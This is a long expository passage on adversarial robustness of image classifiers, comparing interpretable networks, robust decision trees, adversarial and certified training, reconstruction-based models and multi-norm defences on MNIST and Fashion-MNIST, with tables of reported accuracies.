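A gate's weights can be visible without meaning anything to a person. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, tried to make every intermediate feature of a small CNN recognisable. They trained it one layer at a time:

1. Train the current layer and all later ones, with a penalty that keeps most of the layer's outputs near zero.
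2. Show a user what each channel responds to on a sample of images.
3. Freeze the channels that the user recognises as meaningful, such as a horizontal line or a corner.
4. Retrain the others, with a second penalty for duplicating the frozen channels.
5. Repeat until the user has accepted every channel or recognises no new ones, then move on to the next layer.

Pan and Zhang argue that such a network should be more robust because people recognise digits by their strokes, which slight pixel changes hardly affect. But the user chooses a channel's name based only on how it responds to ordinary images. The channel is still a weighted sum of pixels followed by ReLU, so faint changes that a person wouldn't call a line can add up to the same response as a real line.

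The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 channels. Pan and Zhang compared it with an ordinary network of the same design and with one that had only the penalty for sparse outputs.

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 71.2% | 26.5% | 3.7% |
| Sparse outputs only | 98.4% | 77.7% | 35.5% | 5.1% |
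| Features chosen by a user | 98.4% | 79.1% | 39.2% | 6.1% |

The interpretable network was more robust at every budget, with no loss of clean accuracy. At ε = 0.2, its accuracy was 12.7 points higher than the ordinary network's, but sparsity alone accounts for 9.0 of those points. The remaining 3.7 points are weak evidence that choosing recognisable features helps, since the paper gives no results from repeated training runs. At ε = 0.3, all three networks misclassified more than nine in ten images.

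The user's choices seemed to matter more on an easier dataset of 1s, 4s and 7s coloured red, green or blue. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 8.8% for the ordinary network, 19.0% with sparse outputs and 32.1% with features the user chose. The advantage disappeared at ε = 0.2, where all three accuracies were below 4%.

Pan and Zhang also tested the MNIST networks with a Carlini-Wagner-type attack, and the interpretable network again kept more accuracy than the ordinary one. At ε = 0.3, the ordinary network kept 39.6% and the interpretable one 50.3%. These figures are a poor guide to worst-case accuracy, because PGD reduced the same networks to 3.7% and 6.1% at that budget.

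### Why a tiny change can cross a threshold

A decision tree is easier to follow than any of these networks, but its tests can be fragile. Suppose one test checks whether a pixel is brighter than 0.01. Raising a black pixel by three grey levels is an invisible change, but it sends the image down the other branch, just as a white stroke through that pixel would.

Ordinary training doesn't avoid such thresholds, because it picks the pixel and threshold that best separate the classes in the training data and ignores how close the images lie to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, by Chen and colleagues, illustrates the problem with ten points. One split classifies eight correctly, but every point lies so close to it that an attacker can cause all ten to be misclassified. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under any permitted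 change.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found the same weakness in models that separate the digits 2 and 6. Ordinary training often placed thresholds close to 0 or 1. Since most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, a small change can often move a pixel across one of these thresholds. Robust training placed nearly all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. An attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across a threshold in that range.

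Anyone can see this weakness by plotting the thresholds, without running an attack. A CNN's weights offer no comparably simple check.

### Calculating the worst case

In the simplest boosted ensemble, each tree is a stump with a single test, which makes the worst possible attack easy to calculate. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel independently, so it is enough to find the worst value for each pixel and add up the results.

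In the following invented example, a positive total means the prediction is correct, and each contribution changes sign if the pixel crosses its threshold.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Original contribution | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Possible values at ε = 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Worst contribution | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

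The total falls from 0.9 to −0.3, so an adversarial example exists. If the first threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the lowest possible total would be 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and no attack within the budget could succeed.

Deeper trees are harder to certify because several of them may test the same pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst output the attacker can reach in each tree, which gives a lower bound on the model's total output under attack. If the bound is positive, the prediction is guaranteed to be safe. If it is negative, the image may still be safe, since the worst outputs of two trees might require opposite changes to the same pixel. An exact solver can settle these cases, but it took 5.5 days on their MNIST model, compared with 4.6 seconds for the bound.

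### Ordinary and robust trees

Chen and colleagues make trees robust by changing how training chooses a split. For each possible threshold, they find the training images that an attacker could push across it. They score the split in four cases: these images stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides. Training picks the threshold with the highest worst-case score. Andriushchenko and Hein instead choose splits and leaf values to minimise an upper bound on the loss of the whole ensemble under attack.

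The table below shows accuracies calculated from the error rates that Andriushchenko and Hein report. They used an exact solver, so the last column is the true worst-case accuracy on the test images, which no better attack could lower.

| Task | ε | Training of the boosted trees | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s against 6s | 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 10.4% |
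| MNIST, 2s against 6s | 0.3 | Robust splits (Chen and colleagues) | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| MNIST, 2s against 6s | 0.3 | Robust loss (Andriushchenko and Hein) | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | Robust splits | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | Robust loss | 96.4% | 92.0% |
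| MNIST, ten classes | 0.3 | Robust splits | 98.0% | 68.8% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 0.3 | Robust loss | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 0.1 | Robust splits | 85.6% | 34.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 0.1 | Robust loss | 85.8% | 76.8% |

Ordinary boosted trees are extremely fragile on both datasets, even when separating only two classes. Ordinary stumps, the simplest models in the comparison, did no better. They separated sandals from sneakers with 97.6% accuracy on clean images but 0% in the worst case, so simplicity alone gives no protection.

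For all ten classes, Chen and colleagues measured how large a change it took to fool ensembles of 200 trees, each eight levels deep. With ordinary training, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.072 on MNIST and 0.049 on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST figure is little more than half the 0.13 that Carlini and Wagner needed against a CNN. Training with robust splits raised the averages to 0.373 and 0.156, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.0% and 90.3%.

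These distances come from a search that uses only the predicted labels, so the true distances may be much smaller. For an ordinary ensemble separating 2s from 6s, the same search found an average distance of 0.168, while an exact method found 0.064.

Trees trained with the robust loss compare well with the CNNs of the time that had robustness guarantees. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trees had a worst-case accuracy of 76.8%, compared with a certified accuracy of 69.3% for the better of the two CNNs in Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best CNN did better, with 91.95% compared with 87.5% for the trees.

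However, the robust MNIST model loses some interpretability because it adds up the outputs of 37 trees for each of the ten digits, and each tree can be 30 levels deep. A person can plot the thresholds or follow one path through one tree, but can't read 370 trees as a single explanation.

The guarantees also apply only to ℓ∞ changes, so these trees, like the weightless network with one threshold per pixel, may still be easy to fool with large changes to a few pixels.

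### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. Each unit sums the outputs of its curves, Σᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ), where φᵢ is the curve for input i. Researchers often present KANs as more interpretable than ordinary networks because people can plot each curve and sometimes replace it with a simple formula.

Small changes to the input still add up in a KAN as they do in a linear classifier, with the slope of each curve in place of a weight, even though the curves are readable. The curves are normally smooth, so FGSM and PGD can follow their gradients. A KAN could be more robust if its curves were flat around the values that pixels usually take, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

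Researchers have begun to test KANs directly. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) studies them under adversarial attack, and *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) proposes a robustness benchmark for them. A fair comparison would use a KAN and a standard CNN with similar clean accuracy, because a less accurate model can appear to lose less under attack.

### Changing the explanation but not the label

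Some models produce an explanation with each prediction, and an attacker may want to change only the explanation. Such an attack doesn't lower robust accuracy, because the predicted label stays correct.

A prototype model compares an image with stored examples or parts of examples, and predicts the class of the most similar ones. Suppose it stores a 7 with a crossbar, a plain 7 and a 1, and their similarities to a new image are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30. The model predicts 7 because the image resembles the 7 with a crossbar. If an attacker raises the similarity to the plain 7 by 0.03, to 0.51, the prediction is still 7, but the explanation now refers to the plain 7.

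An attacker would have to close a gap of 0.20 to change the label but only 0.02 to change the explanation, so the explanation can be much easier to attack than the prediction. If a neural network computes the similarities, the attacker can follow their gradients with PGD.

A self-explaining network computes each class score as a sum, Σⱼ θⱼ(x)hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) measures how strongly a concept such as a loop is present in image x, and θⱼ(x) is the concept's weight for that image. The products are each concept's contribution to the score, and they serve as the explanation. If a loop contributes 3 and a straight stroke contributes 1, the score is 4. An attack that changes the contributions to 1 and 3 leaves the score the same but reverses the concepts' importance. This is possible because the weights depend on the image. In logistic regression the weights are fixed, so an attacker can change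 a pixel's contribution only by changing that pixel.

Explanations computed after the prediction have the same problem. The usual kind is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the predicted class's score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which researchers altered such maps as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so attackers often replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the change.

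### Does robust training make explanations clearer?

Adversarial training might improve saliency maps even if interpretable designs don't improve robustness. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the input pixels. If the score is nearly linear around the image, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower it by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Training against the attack therefore favors gradients near zero at pixels that aren't needed to classify the image, which would leave a map with fewer highlighted pixels.

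Bhusal and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST in March 2026, using LeNet and adversarial training at ε = 0.1. They also tried adding a block that blurs the first layer's feature maps during this training. They used two kinds of saliency map, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiply the average by the pixel values.

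| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Concentration, plain gradient (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Concentration, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Output instability, plain gradient (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
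| Output instability, integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Faithfulness, plain gradient (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Adversarial training produced more concentrated maps, which also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction the same. But the maps became no more faithful on this dataset. The faithfulness test removes the pixels that a map ranks as most important and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Adversarial training slightly lowered the score for both kinds of map.

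Output instability divides the change in a map by the change in the network's logits. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the higher values as a drawback of adversarial training, because the explanation can change while the output barely moves. However, the ratio also rises if the logits become steadier. For example, if a map changes by 20% while the logits change by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If the map of a robust network changes by only 10% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio doubles to 0.2, although both the map and the output are more stable. This could explain why the maps became more stable under noise but scored worse on this measure.

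The paper's mathematical analysis separates the stability of an explanation from the robustness of a prediction. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), the gradient map is H′(w·x)w. If the image changes from x to x′, the map changes by at most

sup|H″| · ‖w‖₂² · ‖x′ − x‖₂

where H″ measures how sharply H curves. A linear score has no curvature, so its map never changes. Yet linear classifiers are easy to fool, as FGSM showed on 3s and 7s. A perfectly stable explanation can therefore belong to a very fragile model.

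For each class in both datasets, Rao and colleagues found which gates in their networks were in the same state for more than 90% of the images, then searched for an image that would reproduce this pattern. With patterns from clean images, the adversarially trained network produced sharper digits and clothes than the ordinary one. With patterns from attacked images, it still produced images that resembled the right class, while the ordinary network produced mostly noise. These pictures suggest that adversarial training ties the gates more closely to visible shapes, although they judged the resemblance by eye.

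Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network had produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. Comparing maps of the same image side by side, 58% of the students found the version with blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose adversarial training alone and 15% chose ordinary training.

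The ratings combine the two datasets, so they don't show how large the effect is on clothing images alone. They also measure how convincing a map looks rather than whether it is right. On clean Fashion-MNIST images, the networks whose maps the students trusted more were about ten points less accurate.

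## How much accuracy can training restore?

Training on attacked images can restore most of the accuracy an attack removes, if later attacks stay within the norm and budget used in training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this training raises a standard CNN's accuracy under attack from below 1% to about 89%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack rises from 0% to about 75%, but clean accuracy falls by several points.

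### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min_θ Σᵢ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights. If the largest loss within the budget is small enough for every image, no permitted change can fool the network. Mądry and colleagues prefer this formulation because it defines the changes the network should withstand, whereas many earlier defences targeted particular attacks.

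One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, for example 100.
2. Attack each one with PGD from a random start, using the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their true labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, treating the attacked images as fixed.
5. Discard the attacked images, because the next step needs new ones computed against the new weights.

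The four-pixel logistic classifier illustrates the update. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changed the image to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), which lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.3 and gives the true class a probability of 0.43. With a learning rate of 0.5, training adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.29 times the attacked image to the weights, and 0.29 to the bias. The weights change from (2, −1, 3, −2) to about (2.14, −0.86, 3.11, −1.89). The clean image's score rises to 1.02, and the worst score within the budget rises from −0.3 to 0.22, so the attack no longer works on this image.

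Step 4 doesn't account for how new weights change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under certain conditions, because the gradient of a maximum then equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. A real network doesn't meet these conditions exactly, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

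The main practical drawback is the cost. With 40 steps of PGD, each update needs 41 gradient computations instead of one.

Training on FGSM images would take much less computation, but at large perturbation budgets the network can learn to resist FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues saw this on both MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 87.4% of clean images, 90.9% of FGSM images and 0% of PGD images. Accuracy that rises under attack is a warning sign, because FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them.

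### The MNIST network of 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained the standard MNIST design on PGD images at ε = 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. The strongest white-box attack they tried left 89.3% accuracy, and the strongest transferred attack left 95.4%.

Later tests of the same network changed the white-box figure only slightly. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites a new attack that lowered accuracy to 88.79%, and reports 88% under its own collection of ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports 91.1% for a newly trained network of the same design, but this was measured on only 1,000 images, so the margin of error is nearly two percentage points.

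Robust training seems to need a larger network than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny CNN (2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second and 64 dense units) and repeatedly doubled its size. Even the small networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but the smallest ones predicted the same digit for every image after PGD training at ε = 0.3. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

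Their explanation is geometric. A straight boundary may separate two sets of points, but an ℓ∞ budget surrounds each point with a box, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes may have to bend much more. A network too small to represent such a boundary can lower its worst losses at the expense of accuracy.

### Two training budgets on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule's compact network was large enough to avoid this collapse on Fashion-MNIST. Durgule used 20-step PGD to train two robust versions, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The loss gave equal weight to clean and attacked images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked ones.

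| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points at the smaller training budget and 7.2 at the larger one, compared with 0.4 points for the 2017 MNIST network. The LeNet that Bhusal and colleagues trained at ε = 0.1 lost about ten points. Durgule's networks may have kept more of their clean accuracy because the loss included clean images, but the architectures also differ.

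Durgule concludes that robustness does not transfer across perturbation budgets, but the results support this only for attacks larger than the training budget. The network trained at 0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy at 0.2, while the network trained at 0.2 did well at 0.1, beating the one trained at that budget by 2.3 points. This advantage may not be general, because Durgule chose when to stop training by clean validation accuracy, which doesn't necessarily pick the most robust version of a network.

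The attack budget is seldom known in advance, so on these figures training at the larger budget seems the better choice. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raised accuracy at ε = 0.2 by 60 points.

The 68.24% is less certain than the 0% for ordinary training, because a stronger attack could still lower it. In the network trained at 0.2, Durgule measured a cosine similarity of only 0.20 between successive gradients at the start of an attack, compared with 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1. The gradient's direction therefore changes a lot from one step to the next, and PGD may miss some adversarial examples. Three random starts reduce this risk, but an attack that uses no gradients would be a better check.

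### Training for a guarantee

After adversarial training, a network may still fail against a stronger attack. Certified training avoids this uncertainty by calculating bounds on how far any permitted change to the input can move the network's output, and adjusting the weights to tighten those bounds. The simplest method uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

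Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, the two pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, and ε = 0.1.

| | Lowest value | Clean value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel x₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Pixel x₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The lowest output combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. ReLU replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. The resulting interval is an input to the next layer, and the calculation continues until every class score has a lowest and a highest value. If the lowest score of the true class is above the highest score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

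During training, the loss uses the lowest score for the true class and the highest for the others. Calculating these scores takes about twice the work of an ordinary prediction, so the method can need less computation than 40 steps of PGD.

The bounds can be too pessimistic because they treat each unit separately. Suppose a second unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the true class leads by the first unit minus the second plus 0.3. The interval calculation gives a lowest possible lead of 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, so it can't certify the image. But the first unit reaches its minimum when x₁ is 0.5, and the second reaches its maximum when x₁ is 0.7, so the two can't happen together. The true lowest lead is 0.1, and the image is safe. Certified training therefore has to find weights that are both robust and easy to verify.

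On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best CNN in Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison has a certified accuracy of 91.95%, which is higher than the 2017 network's 88% to 89% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and Boneh describe the guarantees of certified defences as much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training attains, but the best certified results in the comparison don't fit that description on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

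On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, their boosted trees have a guaranteed accuracy of 76.8%, which is higher than the 75.26% accuracy of Durgule's network, trained at ε = 0.2, under PGD. The trees also have higher clean accuracy.

### What did the MNIST network learn?

The success on MNIST is partly due to its images, whose pixels are mostly black or white. If a model rounds every pixel at 0.5, an attack at ε = 0.3 can't change the rounded value of a black or white pixel, just as it can't push one across the thresholds of the robust trees. But it can raise a grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, which rounds to 1 instead of 0.

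Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold in this way. In an average MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels (6%) fall in this range, and more than 80% are exactly 0 or 1. So rounding removes most of the attacker's options but very little information about the digit.

Mądry and colleagues found that their robust network had learned something similar. Only three of its 32 first-layer filters had any effect, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for one pixel, which is zero until the pixel passes a threshold, rather than detecting an edge or a curve. In the version of the network that Tramèr and Boneh inspected, two of the thresholds were about 0.3 and the other was about 0.7. An attack with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a white pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7, so the thresholds sit close to these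 limits.

This also explains why the network's accuracy drops sharply when the budget is slightly above 0.3. Black pixels can then rise above the lower threshold, so the attacker can influence the filters across the whole background.

It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from thresholding alone. A CNN that rounded its inputs, with no adversarial training, had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative attack at ε = 0.3, about the same as the 2017 network. Schott and colleagues tested their own CNN with rounded inputs more thoroughly. It kept 70% accuracy under the basic iterative method, and 64% when they counted an image as correct only if the CNN classified it correctly under every attack. Rounding therefore accounts for a large part of the gain over a standard CNN, but adversarial training adds to it.

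Mądry and colleagues also tried to build the learned tricks into a network by hand, but it misclassified every test image under PGD. One possible reason is that ReLU thresholds don't round pixel values to 0 or 1. When a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.7, the output of a filter with a threshold of 0.3 still falls from 0.7α to 0.4α, so the later layers must also learn to tolerate that change.

Thresholding should help less on Fashion-MNIST because more pixels lie close to any threshold and a network needs the intermediate greys to tell similar classes apart. This is consistent with Durgule's results, where clean accuracy fell more on Fashion-MNIST.

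But networks must learn more than thresholds from adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites evidence that adversarially trained networks tend to use only features strongly correlated with the correct label. Such networks would resemble the earlier classifier that used one strong feature and ignored 400 weak ones. This could happen on clothing images as well as on digits.

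### Is the robust MNIST network really robust?

Schott and colleagues argue that MNIST was far from solved in 2018, and make four criticisms of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues.

The model trained by Mądry and colleagues resists only ℓ∞ attacks. The median ℓ2 change needed to fool it was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for a standard CNN. It was less robust than the standard CNN in the ℓ0 norm, where changing 4 pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with 9 for the CNN. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks up to a budget of 4.5, but they had used PGD, which relies on gradients. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, found much smaller changes that fooled the model.

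Schott and colleagues call this overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh reply that the term is somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. They add that some loss of robustness in other norms may be unavoidable. The criticism still matters if ℓ∞ training was meant to make a network recognize digits the way people do.

Whether this network is much better than the CNN with rounded inputs depends on the measure. The median ℓ∞ distance was 0.34 for both, but at ε = 0.3 this network's accuracy was 88% and the rounded CNN's was 64%. The median describes only the middle of the distribution, and the rounded CNN has many more images that fail at smaller budgets.

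*It classifies meaningless images with high confidence.* Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network assigned at least 90% probability to a chosen digit. With both the standard CNN and the robust one, this produced images that people couldn't recognise. This is a weakness, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy, which is measured on real digits with small changes.

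Schott and colleagues judged by eye that the adversarial changes needed to fool the network were clearly visible but didn't make a digit look like the class the network predicted. This suggests that the network's decision boundaries still differ from those a person would draw.

### Classifying by reconstruction

As an alternative, Schott and colleagues built a model called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder learns to generate images like its training images from a short list of numbers, the latent code z. To classify an image x, the model searches for the code that lets each autoencoder reproduce x as well as possible. The score for class c is

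max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − KL(z) ]

where G_c(z) is the generated image, σ sets how heavily reconstruction errors count, and KL(z) penalises codes that are unusual for that digit. The model predicts the class with the highest score after rescaling. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

A small change to an image changes its reconstruction distances only slightly, which gives some protection. Suppose the closest 3 that the model can generate is at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the image and the closest 8 is at a distance of 4. A change of length ε can raise the first distance to at most 2 + ε and reduce the second to no lower than 4 − ε. If we ignore the penalty on codes, the image stays closer to a 3 as long as ε is below 1. Schott and colleagues use a fuller version of this argument to calculate a guaranteed ℓ2 distance, which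 averages 0.69 over the test set. The guarantee depends on the search finding the best code.

Another version, Binary ABS, rounds the pixels first. The table gives accuracies under the combination of all the attacks tried in each norm.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN with rounded inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
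| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Neither ABS model does well in all three norms. ABS is strong in ℓ2 and ℓ0 but almost as weak as a standard CNN in ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3, and rounding largely reverses that. Schott and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.3 favours the adversarially trained network and that 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS. Their adversarial examples for the ABS models often looked like something between two digits, so the models' mistakes seem closer to those a person might make.

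The ABS results also depend on how good the attacks were. An attacker can't compute exact gradients through the search for a code, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that need only labels, and designed one specifically for ABS. They acknowledge that a better attack may exist, and the guaranteed average of 0.69 is far enough below the median of 2.3 found by attack to allow for one.

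The approach is also hard to extend. It needs a separate generator for every class, and a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Several norms at once

If an attacker can choose the norm for each image, a model's accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under the norm where it does worst. From the table above, that limit is 8% for one ABS model and 39% for the other.

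Tramèr and Boneh tried to do better by training on attacks in several norms. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, they used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes. An ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white. They used the MNIST design of Mądry and colleagues and combined several attacks in each norm. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

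| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ1, ε = 10 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average loss | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, worst loss | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

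The network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks is hardly more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than one with ordinary training, but PGD makes it look much more robust. It kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, more than the 74.7% of the network trained against that attack, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

Tramèr and Boneh trace the difference to the learned thresholds. A filter such as ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) outputs 0 for a black pixel and has zero slope there, so its gradient gives PGD no information about what would happen if the pixel rose above 0.3. This doesn't weaken an ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.3, which can't raise a black pixel above that threshold. But an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels fully white, and PGD has no gradient to select them with. This gradient masking arose even though the network was trained against a strong attack, which researchers had thought would prevent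 it.

The two networks trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. During training, PGD then produced ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples that were too weak, so the networks appeared robust to these attacks but were not. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients or extending certified training to several norms, but both take a lot of computation.

Better training might not remove the problem entirely, because some features are robust in one norm and fragile in another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial dataset with one strong feature, usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features whose averages differ slightly between the classes. A small ℓ∞ change can make all the weak features point to the wrong class, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature. If an input's strong feature points to the positive class and its weak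 features point to the negative class, it could be a positive example after an ℓ∞ attack or a negative one after an ℓ1 attack, and no classifier can tell which. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are more complex than this, and the trade-off is less severe on MNIST. Their best network kept 52.4% accuracy against all three norms, which would be impossible if any two of them conflicted as strongly as in the proof.

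Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved on this by changing the attack used in training. Tramèr and Boneh ran a complete attack in each norm and then combined the results, while Maini and colleagues chose between the norms at every step. From the current image, they took one step in each norm, projected each result back into that norm's budget, and continued from the one with the highest loss. A single attack could therefore switch from ℓ2 to ℓ1 steps partway through.

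At the same three budgets, their MNIST network kept 58.4% accuracy. That is 16 points above the best result they report for the ABS models and the simpler ways of combining attacks (42.1%), but only 6 points above the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh measured for their own network. The two papers used different training runs and tests, and the smaller gain is the more cautious estimate.

Tramèr and Boneh found that rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, which none of these norms describes well, reduced the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy to almost zero. Training on both rotations and ℓ∞ attacks worked much better than training on three norms together. The network trained on both kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker could choose either attack for each image. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change in the same image.

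## Which benchmarks measure this, and when can a figure be trusted?

The main public rankings of robust models no longer cover MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Two older tables still give dependable MNIST accuracies at ε = 0.3. One comes from a contest to attack a single robust network, and the other lists ten defended networks under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Fashion-MNIST has no such table, so readers have to judge each paper's attack themselves. Readers can trust a robust accuracy if the paper states the norm, budget and pixel scale, runs several different attacks for long enough, and tests thousands of images.

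### The MNIST Challenge

In mid-2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their adversarially trained CNN in the *MNIST challenge*. Entrants submitted a file of altered versions of the 10,000 test images, in which each pixel could differ from the original by at most 0.3 and had to stay between 0 and 1. The organisers ran the network on the file and published its accuracy. The network, test images and pixel limits were the same for every entry, so any difference in accuracy between two entries came from the attack.

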